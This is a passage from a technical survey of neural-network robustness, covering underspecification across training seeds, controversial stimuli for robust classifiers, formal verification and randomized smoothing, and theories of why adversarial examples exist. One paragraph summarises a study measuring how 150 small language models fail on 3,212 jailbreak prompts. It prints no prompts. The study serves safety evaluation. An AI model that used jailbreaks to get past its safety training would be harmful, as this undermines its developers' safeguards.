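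Researchers use error consistency mainly to compare models with people. In *LAION-C* (2025), a test of vision models on heavily distorted images, error consistency between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 current models on recognising objects from filled silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those had as much error consistency with people as people have with one another.

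The count of four is rough because Athreya and Malladi used 80 silhouettes, while Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per classifier and an accuracy near 75%. A model can also score lower simply because it is more accurate than people. When Klein and colleagues recalculated an earlier comparison of 52 vision models with people, they confirmed that people resemble one another more than models resemble people. But the ranking of the models was uncertain, because each model's confidence interval overlapped with its neighbour's.

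### Underspecification

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how common this is. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance details of training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection. They then stress-tested both sets of models, including on the harshest level of several ImageNet-C corruptions. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation between copies, in percentage points.

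| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | Spread | BiT accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |

The ResNet-50 copies have nearly identical scores in the first row, but their accuracy on pixelated images varies more than twenty times as much. A copy's score on ordinary images poorly predicted its score on corrupted ones. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 16% of ordinary images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows objects in varied settings and positions.

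D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a better-known fault, in which the training data reward the wrong cue. One skin-lesion classifier, for example, had learned to rely on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so one would expect every copy of the classifier to learn it. Copies from an underspecified procedure differ from one another, so one of them may well be dependable, but the developer can't identify it using the ordinary test set. Ten copies of another skin-condition classifier differed more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall, although in all but one of these types the extra variation could plausibly be due to chance.

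Networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in their robustness to small perturbations. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy averaged 99.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. For each of 100 images, they then ran a program that tries to prove that no change below a set size limit alters the network's answer. At the limit where the networks differed most, the program succeeded on 54% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 29 points. Le and Cao stopped each attempt after five minutes, so some of the variation may reflect how hard a network is to analyse rather than how easily it errs.

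Choosing the seed with the best result is not a reliable remedy. Le and Cao split their 100 images into halves. On MNIST, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, but on pictures of frost on Mars, the correlation between the networks' results on the two halves was as low as 0.31.

Language models show a related effect. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pre-trained three language models on each of 25 data mixtures. They then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, producing 150 models. Each had one billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to obtain something a model has been trained to refuse, and recorded how often each prompt succeeded.

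Two models from the same pre-training run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models trained on the same data in separate runs, only slightly above the 0.779 for models trained on different data. Repeating a run with its original seed gave a correlation of only 0.844, because tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out the arithmetic are enough to make training diverge.

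By contrast, the data mixture accounted for about half of the variation in models' average failure rates, and the pre-training run for about a third. A developer who compared only averages would learn something about the data but miss that each run has its own weak points. Chang and colleagues' automatic judge overcounted failures, but when they labelled responses from four models by hand, models from the same run still matched each other more closely. They held the training recipe constant rather than a test score, so their result is a looser case of underspecification than D'Amour and colleagues'.

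Chance differences between runs also undermine claims that one method beats another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calculates that if changing the random seed alone moves a medical-imaging score by one point, two methods must differ by more than three points to safely claim that one is better. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, the score on 1,000 questions had a sampling error of ±3.4 points, and changing the seed moved the score about twice as much. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that even medical models with statistically indistinguishable performance gave conflicting predictions for the same patient.

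### Images that split robust classifiers

If two models do equally well on ordinary data, the most informative inputs are the ones on which they disagree. Researchers create inputs called controversial stimuli to cause such disagreements, then use human judgments to determine which model, if either, is closer to people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, made them for four ImageNet classifiers with high robust accuracy: ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. All four were adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255 and kept between 42% and 62% accuracy under AutoAttack.

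Reznik and colleagues did not add small changes to photographs. They used BigGAN, a program that generates pictures from a list of numbers, and searched for numbers that produced a controversial picture. For each picture they chose two classifiers and gave each its own target category, say "lion" for the first and "race car" for the second. The search minimised

−log p₁(lion) − log p₂(race car)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to their targets. The sum approaches zero only when both classifiers are almost certain of different answers. The search method uses no gradients, so gradient masking could not mislead it.

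The study used six pairs of classifiers and 56 ways to assign two of eight categories to a pair. Keeping three pictures for each combination gave 1,008 pictures. Sixty participants each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two target categories and saying whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten people judged each picture.

On pictures designed to target it, each classifier agreed with people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The majority choice of the other nine viewers matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not simply too strange to recognise. The classifiers' agreement with people stayed near 50% even for pictures on which all ten viewers gave the same answer. When participants were certain, the classifiers matched 48.0% to 52.6% of their choices, while the majority of other viewers matched about 93%.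 On a finer measure that accounted for confidence, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L matched people weakly, and the other two classifiers' match was indistinguishable from chance.

The four classifiers' agreement with people must average 50%, because the two classifiers behind each picture always give opposite answers, and a person who agrees with one disagrees with the other. An individual classifier could still have scored much higher. When Reznik and colleagues simulated viewers who shared one classifier's preferences, with a realistic amount of human inconsistency, that classifier reached 85.5% to 87.9% agreement on the pictures aimed at it. The informative result is that none of the four stood out as closer to people than the others.

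They also showed all the pictures to 17 other robust classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard, none of which had been used to make them. On average, these classifiers agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap is smaller than the earlier one partly because the search had exploited peculiarities of the two targeted classifiers, which other models only partly share. The original four classifiers also did better, at 64.6% to 72.0%, on pictures that targeted the others. The human baseline differs too, because one person's answer is a less reliable guide to another's than the majority answer of nine people. Comparing a single model with a single person is fairer, and the remaining gap can't be explained by a search directed against the models.

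Among the 17 models, higher robust accuracy was not associated with closer agreement with people, although 17 is too few to rule out a modest link. The pictures were also computer-generated, covered eight categories and lay far outside any norm ball around a photograph. Adversarial training keeps a classifier's answers stable close to its training images, but it does not guarantee that the classifier will draw the boundary between "lion" and "race car" where people would on inputs like these.

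### Stability from ignoring the input

A model can also be too stable, giving the same answer even when the relevant content has changed. Researchers call this excessive invariance. It is easy to mistake for robustness, because a program that labels every picture "cat" has a flip rate of 0% under any attack.

Ibrahim and Salama (2026), in *ACTS*, found a clear example while testing whether AI systems can identify a cipher, or encryption method, from the encrypted file it produces. Of the seven possible ciphers, some encrypt data in blocks of 8 bytes and others in blocks of 16, so a file's length is a clue. They wrote a fixed rule based only on length. For instance, a multiple of 16 suggests the AES family, and a multiple of 8 but not 16 suggests the older DES family. They compared this rule with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, which they trained on measurements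 of the files' length and contents. They then altered 700 files and recorded the flip rates, or how often the predicted cipher changed.

| Alteration | Length rule | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| One random byte changed | 0% | 4.3% |
| Ten random bytes changed | 0% | 8.6% |
| 16 zero bytes at the start | 0% | 76.1% |
| 16 zero bytes at the end | 0% | 71.4% |
| File size manipulated | 100% | 100% |

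The rule identified only 44% to 51% of the 700 files correctly, depending on how it settled borderline cases, against 62% for the random forest. It looks far more robust in the first four rows, but Ibrahim and Salama call this robustness "vacuous" because the rule never uses the bytes that the alterations changed. Encrypting the same message with AES-128 and then with AES-256, two of the seven ciphers, produces files of the same length, so the rule must give both the same answer even though the correct answers differ.

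The 0% was measured on this rule, not on a language model. Ibrahim and Salama based the rule on how language models reasoned in a pilot, but they did not test a live model on the altered files. Their live tests do suggest a similar weakness. Three language models identified the cipher for 71.7% of files when the file name included the cipher's name, and for 30.8% from the contents alone, where guessing would give 14.3%. Models that rely so heavily on the name would probably give the same answer after a change to the file's contents, and might do so even if the new contents came from another cipher.

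Testers therefore need to pair the flip rate with a second measure, which is how often a model changes its answer when it should. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", they can test a rewording that keeps the same answer and an altered question, "What is the capital of Austria?", that has a different one. Suppose, using invented figures, that one model changes its answer on 3% of the rewordings and 95% of the altered questions, and another on 0% and 40%. The second model would look better on the rewordings alone, even though it fails to change its answer on 60% of the altered questions.

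## Proving that no small change alters the answer

An attack can show that an altered image makes a model err, but if the attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A certificate is a mathematical proof that every input in a stated region gets the same answer, so it excludes even failures that no attack has found yet. Suppose a model classifies 100 test images correctly. Attacks change its answer on 50, and certificates cover 40 of the rest. The remaining ten are undecided, so between 40 and 50 of the images are robust.

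*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the standard form of the problem. For a network Φ, a set of inputs X and a set of unsafe outputs S, a verifier tries to show that Φ(x) is outside S for every x in X. For an image classifier, X is usually a norm ball around one image, and S contains every output in which a wrong category has the highest logit.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) divides verification methods into exact and conservative ones. An exact verifier determines whether a region contains a failing input. A conservative verifier either certifies the region or gives no answer, which can happen even when the region is safe. Exact verification is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every network, so verifiers for large networks are usually conservative.

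### The maximum safe radius

Wu (2020), in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, defines the maximum safe radius of an input as the largest distance within which no adversarial example exists. A successful attack gives an upper bound on this radius, and a proof of safety gives a lower bound. Wu's algorithms bring the two bounds together by using a limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input. Averaging the radius over a data set gives a measure of the whole network's robustness.

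The two-input model used earlier to illustrate FGSM is simple enough that we can calculate its maximum safe radius exactly. Its score is s = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 0.2, which is 0.10 at the input (0.50, 0.40). Moving both values by r in the worst directions lowers the score by 7r, so the maximum safe radius in ℓ∞ distance is 0.10 ÷ 7, or about 0.014. In ℓ2 distance it is 0.10 ÷ √(3² + 4²) = 0.02. The FGSM step of 0.03 succeeded because it was about twice the ℓ∞ radius.

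### Bound propagation

For a network with many layers, a verifier can start with the range of each input and calculate the range of every neuron, layer by layer. Most of the networks in this field use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a neuron that computes

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.3, 0.5]

The difference ranges from 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 to 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. ReLU sets negative values to 0, so a lies in [0, 0.3].

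These bounds are exact, but they become loose when the verifier combines neurons. Let a second neuron compute b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which lies in [0, 0.1]. If the next layer adds a and b, interval arithmetic gives [0, 0.4]. The true maximum is 0.3, because a and b are never positive together. If a third layer then subtracts a from that sum, the true result is just b, in [0, 0.1], but interval arithmetic gives [−0.3, 0.4]. After three layers, the calculated range is seven times as wide as the true range. A verifier using these intervals could not prove that the value stays below 0.2, although it does.

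Splitting the problem into cases tightens the bounds. When x₁ is at least x₂, b is zero and the sum is at most 0.3. When x₁ is smaller, a is zero and the sum is at most 0.1, so the true maximum across both cases is 0.3. Only unstable neurons, whose ReLU input range includes both negative and positive numbers, need splitting. But each split can double the number of cases, so 30 unstable neurons can produce about a billion. Verifiers therefore use branch and bound, which splits a case only if its bounds are too loose to settle it.

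Another remedy is to replace the intervals with a shape that records how values depend on one another. One such shape is the zonotope, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as all the points reachable from a centre by moving along each of a set of fixed directions by any amount between −1 and 1. The sum a + b and the value a share directions, so a cancels when the third layer subtracts it. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026), intervals proved 14.4% of the queries on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, while zonotopes proved 58.1% and took about a fifth longer.

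### Reusing one proof for another

Das and colleagues mainly wanted to save work between related proofs. An attacker who can set any three pixels of an MNIST digit to any brightness can choose from about 80 million sets of three. A proof that 100 particular pixels can all vary without changing the answer covers the 161,700 sets of three among them, but one image can still require tens of thousands of proofs.

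To reuse a finished proof, the verifier takes the neurons' ranges at a middle layer, widens them as far as it can while the rest of the proof still holds, and stores the result as a template. If a later query's ranges at that layer fit inside the template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

Das and colleagues ran up to 750,000 queries, generated in two ways, on each of 12 networks. An existing policy, which always placed one template at layers 2 and 3, made verification up to 1.91 times as fast on networks trained to be easy to certify. It slowed verification by up to 14% on many networks with ordinary or adversarial training, because the verifier kept checking templates that almost never matched. On the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, 0.0% of queries matched.

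Reuse was least successful in the early layers. Altering different pixels makes different neurons unstable there, and a template that covers many queries has to allow for all of them, which makes its ranges too loose for the rest of the proof to hold. Later layers produce more matches, but each match saves less work. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, choosing the layer better raised the match rate from 0.5% under the fixed policy to 88.7%.

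Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, runs 200 sample queries per image to determine whether to use templates and where to put them. It was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy on average, and part of this modest gain comes from not sharing proofs in some cases.

### What verifiers can now handle

An annual competition runs verifiers on the same queries, using hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN won. This verifier combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows some of its results.

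| Network and task | Parameters | Queries decided |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGG-16 queries allowed anywhere from one pixel to all of them to change, and those that allow only a few to change are much easier than a full norm ball. The transformers have only two or three layers, but they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, which are harder to bound than ReLU. The people who proposed the CIFAR-100 and transformer queries had also removed those that a simple method could prove.

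Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. A false proof among them would probably go unnoticed, because the proposers had removed images with known adversarial examples. The organisers penalised ACT for ten wrong or unsupported answers on other tasks. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a set of queries with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second, deciding 3,108 queries with no penalties.

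A verifier is a program and can contain bugs. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the network they analyse rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that rounding can change the verdict on a counterexample very close to the boundary. They eventually want to require verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check.

Training a network to be easy to verify also lowers its accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network in the competition classified 57% of clean images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 35% at a budget of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 87% clean accuracy and kept 44% under AutoAttack at the same budget, though the second figure is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy. At 2/255, a network of the same design reached 84% clean and 66% certified accuracy.

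Such proofs are still mostly out of reach for language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, and a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all. Verifiers can avoid this search by restricting the inputs to a set whose structure a proof can exploit. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies proofs to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, but the proofs cover how its early layers distribute attention among tokens, not the text it produces.

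### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoid analysing the layers of a network, f, by building a new classifier, g, around it. To classify an image, this smoothed classifier makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs f on all of them, and returns the most common answer.

Let pA be the probability that f gives this answer under the noise. If pA is above one half, Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

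R = σΦ⁻¹(pA)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For pA = 0.9 that position is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is about 0.64.

The proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced the observed pA. Suppose an attacker shifts the image by a vector δ. The shift moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the original answer loses the most ground if f has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. In that case its probability falls to

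Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − |δ| ÷ σ)

In the example, a shift of 0.4 lowers the probability from 90% to about 68%, which leaves the answer unchanged. At a shift of 0.64, the probability reaches 50%, and g's answer might change. The argument uses no property of f except pA, so it works for a network of any size or design.

The guarantee applies to g and not to f, which may still change its answer within the radius. It also covers only the stability of the answer, so g can misclassify an image that has a large certified radius.

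Since nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, the program estimates a lower limit by sampling. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, and the certified radius drops from 0.64 to about 0.56. At this confidence level, the sampling procedure would give too high a limit at most once in 1,000 runs. If the limit is right, all the points in the ball are safe, not just 99.9% of them.

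On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at 3.0. The larger radius needed more noise, which lowered accuracy on clean images from 67% to 44%. The sampling is also slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 samples per image. At that rate, 50,000 images would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

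### Estimates and average guarantees

Some robustness scores resemble certificates but prove nothing about individual inputs. The CLEVER score, introduced in 2018, estimates how far an input is from the nearest error. Dividing the model's margin by the steepest rate at which it can fall nearby would give a certified radius, but Cohen and colleagues note that this rate is intractable to compute for general networks. CLEVER instead estimates the rate statistically from gradients sampled around the input. If the sample misses a steep spot, the score is too high.

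For the linear model above, the gradient is the same everywhere, so this calculation gives the correct ℓ2 radius of 0.02. The version from the gradient masking example, which first rounds its inputs to the nearest tenth, has a gradient of zero at almost every point. At the input (0.54, 0.44), the calculation would give an unlimited safe radius from sampled gradients, even though lowering x₁ and raising x₂, each by 0.03, flips the answer.

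High probabilistic robustness does not prove that every small change leaves the answer intact. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 model withstood random noise but failed under attack. Randomized smoothing also samples noise, but it uses the sample to estimate pA, the probability that the base classifier returns the top class under noise. The theorem then uses that estimate to certify the smoothed classifier's prediction at every point within the radius.

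An average guarantee is weaker than a certificate but stronger than an estimate. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the smoothing certificate with a check that takes little compute and approves or rejects each prediction. They calibrate it on a sample of unaltered inputs and guarantee that, on average, an attacker will flip the prediction and the check will still approve it for at most 5% of future inputs. For ImageNet images at a radius of 0.14, this reduced the certification step from 1,950 runs of the model to one, although choosing the label took another 50. The share of images approved fell from 70% to 56%. Zargarbashi and colleagues stress that the 5% limit is not guaranteed for any particular input, class or group, so the errors could all fall on one kind of image.

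### Are the certified regions realistic?

Certified regions are often tiny, and real changes, such as fog or a small turn of the camera, seldom stay inside them. An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 on an ImageNet photograph allows one colour value to change by the whole brightness scale, or 1,000 values to change by about eight of its 255 steps each. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values, each can change by less than one step.

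However, a verifier can work with a region defined by a realistic change. One set of competition queries puts a second network in front of a digit classifier. The second network turns a few numbers into a slanted version of a digit, so a small range of those numbers describes a family of slanted digits. Six tools decided all 72 queries, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other eight. The proofs cover only the slants that the second network can produce, which may differ from those in real handwriting.

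Another set of queries covers camera movement in a room, but only up to a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Each pixel can vary independently between its lowest and highest value during the movement, so the region includes images that no real camera position would produce. The competition's queries for sentence classifiers have a similar problem. A language model converts a sentence and its rewordings into points, and the verifier checks the smallest box that contains them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes, but these may not correspond to any sentence.

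The reply to the objection is stronger for control systems, which often have few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and the queries cover ranges of these numbers instead of small changes to one recorded encounter. Three tools decided all 186 queries, proving the property in 139 and finding a violation in 47. Another 12 queries concern whether a safety condition holds for every state in a controller's bounded range, with two to six variables, and three tools decided them all.

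## Why a small change in the input can change the answer

Attacks and certificates can show whether an image has an error nearby, but not why a network that labels thousands of unfamiliar photographs correctly has errors so close to them. Part of the reason is that an image contains thousands of numbers, and small changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the score. Researchers still disagree about why training produces scores that are so easy to shift.

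### Small changes that add up

Take a linear score with n inputs:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Adding a change δᵢ to each input moves the score by the sum of all the products wᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, no δᵢ can be larger than ε, so no product can be larger than ε|wᵢ|. An attacker reaches that limit on every input at once by giving each δᵢ the same sign as its weight, or the opposite sign to push the score down. The largest possible shift is therefore

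ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each input can change by up to ε = 8/255, the score can shift by at most 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If each input instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects on the score cancel, and the typical shift is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or about 0.017. The largest shift would change the category of an image whose score is 0.5 above the decision boundary, but a random shift would have to be about 29 times its typical size to do so.

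With equal-sized weights, the gap between FGSM and random noise therefore grows as √n, and is about 55-fold for a CIFAR-10 image.

In *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) compared random noise with FGSM attacks on GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89% on clean images and stayed at 89% when they moved every value by 0.1 in a random direction, but fell to 18% when they moved every value by 0.1 in the direction given by FGSM. They also attacked a physics network whose only input is a temperature. With a single input, random noise moves in the attacker's direction half the time, so an attack has much less of an advantage. FGSM still caused larger errors at most temperatures, but at one of them random noise did more damage because the slope changed within the step.

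### The distance to the decision boundary

The same reasoning gives an estimate of how far an input is from an error. Let m(x) be the margin at input x. For a small change δ,

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + ∇m(x) · δ

where ∇m(x) is the gradient of the margin with respect to the input. A change of ℓ2 size r can lower the margin by at most about r times the length of that gradient. The margin therefore reaches zero at a distance of roughly

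r ≈ m(x) ÷ ‖∇m(x)‖₂

The estimated ℓ∞ distance is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. With a margin of 0.5 and 3,072 entries of size 0.01, it is 0.5 ÷ 30.72, or 0.016, which is about four brightness steps out of 255. The estimated ℓ2 distance is 0.90.

An input can be close to an error because its margin is small or because the margin falls steeply as the input changes. Margins alone are a poor way to compare two models, since rescaling a model's logits changes its margins and gradients by the same factor and leaves the distance from each input to the nearest error unchanged.

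A wrong answer with a lower score can be nearer than the runner-up. In the earlier photograph of a cat, "dog" was 0.5 behind and "truck" was 6.1 behind. If the gradient of the gap between "cat" and "dog" has length 0.5, "dog" is at a distance of 1.0. If the gradient for "truck" has length 10, "truck" is only 0.61 away. Estimating the distance to the nearest wrong answer therefore requires dividing each wrong answer's gap by the length of its gradient and taking the smallest result. Like FGSM, this method is exact only for a linear model.

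### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Engineers choose components such as ReLU partly because nearly linear functions are easy to train. When the team perturbed an image of a handwritten digit by increasing amounts along the FGSM direction, the logits changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions rather than tiny isolated pockets.

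"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" compares conventional neural networks with a radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives a confident answer only near patterns it has stored. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) fooled the RBF network on 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for a conventional network. RBF networks recognise new examples less well, and the researchers could not train deeper versions that were both accurate and resistant to FGSM.

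The linear account also offers a reason for attacks transferring between networks. If networks trained on the same task resemble one linear classifier, a change aligned with that classifier's weights should affect them all. Goodfellow and colleagues took digits altered to fool a deep network and tested them on a linear classifier and the RBF network. When the linear classifier and the deep network both erred, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the deep network, the figure was 54.3%. The team acknowledged that the linear account explains many of the shared mistakes but not all.

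A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of its input space, and a program can find every region that a straight path crosses. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. This rules out the strict version of the linear account, in which one linear formula covers both images. A looser version remains possible because the slope can stay similar from one region to the next.

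Linearity also can't explain why adversarial training helps so much. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network is far harder to fool than an ordinary one. Both take 3,072 inputs and have the same kind of components, so the difference must come from what each network learned.

### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks learn real patterns that happen to be fragile. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. In a task with two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. Suppose a faint texture measures +0.1 on average in cats and −0.1 in dogs, and an attacker can shift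 it by 0.3 without any visible change. The texture helps to classify ordinary photographs, but the attacker can make it average −0.2 in cats and +0.2 in dogs, so that it indicates the wrong animal.

Their main experiment trained a network on images that look mislabelled:

1. They took each training image, such as a dog, and chose a target category, such as "cat".
2. They altered the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat.
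3. They labelled the altered image "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

With random targets, the new network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was still 43.7% in a harder version, where each category had a fixed target, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network could not have learned to recognize real cats from the alterations if they had been meaningless noise.

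This is also evidence against limited data as the main cause. A network trained on 50,000 images might pick up accidental patterns in that sample, but those patterns would not help it classify new photographs. They also would not explain Szegedy and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer of adversarial examples between networks to fragile patterns that the networks share. They used a ResNet-50 to make the mislabelled images with fixed targets, then trained five network designs on them. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

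The patterns may depend on how a network learns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the patterns are of little use to networks trained without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image, and called them shortcuts of a particular way of training. The patterns are therefore not equally useful to all networks, but most image classifiers do train on labels. The patterns may also be related to what people see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are small fragments of recognisable features and look meaningless only in isolation.

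### Errors that belong to one network

Some adversarial examples don't use shared patterns. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, altered images to fool one network without changing the answers of four others that had the same design and training data but different random seeds. When they repeated the mislabelling experiment with these images and random targets, the new network reached only 11.3% accuracy, against 62.0% with ordinary adversarial examples. Most of the errors also disappeared after a random flip, crop, rotation or colour change. The attacked network then classified 85.7% of the images correctly, but it still gave the wrong answer for 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples.

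Crawford and colleagues measured how common such errors are by comparing the four other networks' combined output before and after each successful attack. They divided the change by the usual difference in output between clean images of the two categories. A result near 1 means the attack changed something all the networks respond to, and a result near 0 means it exploited a quirk of one network.

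For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 at a budget of 3/255, but only 0.2% did at 8/255. For an adversarially trained version, the share was 36.6% at 8/255 and 3.5% at 32/255. Both explanations are therefore right over different ranges of budgets, with quirks mattering most when the budget is small. However, because all the networks have the same architecture, the measure would wrongly count a weakness of that architecture as a pattern in the data.

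Training can make quirks less common without making shared patterns harder to exploit. Sharpness-aware minimization, which searches for weights that still give a low loss when changed slightly, reduced the share of quirks at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%. But it left the average ℓ2 change needed to exploit a shared pattern at 0.38, while adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

Ilyas and colleagues filtered the training data by rebuilding the images to keep mainly the features that a robust network uses, but this helps less than their account might suggest. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, ordinary training on the filtered images gave 42.2% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for training on normal images. At 8/255, it gave only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 used shared patterns, so the network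 had apparently learned fragile features even from the filtered images.

### Too many features in too little space

A network's internal layers often have to represent more features than they have dimensions. The features are then stored in overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition, so increasing one also changes others. For example, if six categories are spaced evenly around a plane, neighbouring categories are 60 degrees apart, and adding one unit of evidence for a category adds half a unit to each of its neighbours.

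Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks in which they could control this crowding. Each input contained numerical evidence for several categories, and the correct answer was the category with the largest total. They could therefore check that an attack had changed the network's answer but not the correct one. To move an input from category j to category k, they prove that the best ℓ2 change is proportional to

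Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

Here W maps the input to the crowded internal representation, and wₖ and wⱼ are the directions the network uses to compute its scores for the two categories. The expression is the gradient of the gap between the two logits, so it gives the steepest route to the boundary. The changes PGD found pointed in almost exactly this direction, with a cosine similarity (where 1 means identical directions) of 0.97 for six categories in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 categories in 30.

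As separately trained networks arranged their categories more similarly, the transfer rate of attacks between them rose from 5% to 98%. This similarity explains why attacks transfer between some networks and not others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), which also experiments on ResNet-18, argues that adversarial changes look like noise because features are crowded together, so an attack also nudges many unrelated features that share directions with its target.

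Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial vulnerability. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for 3s and 7s, for example, had no hidden layer where features could be in superposition, yet it misclassified almost every image perturbed with FGSM.

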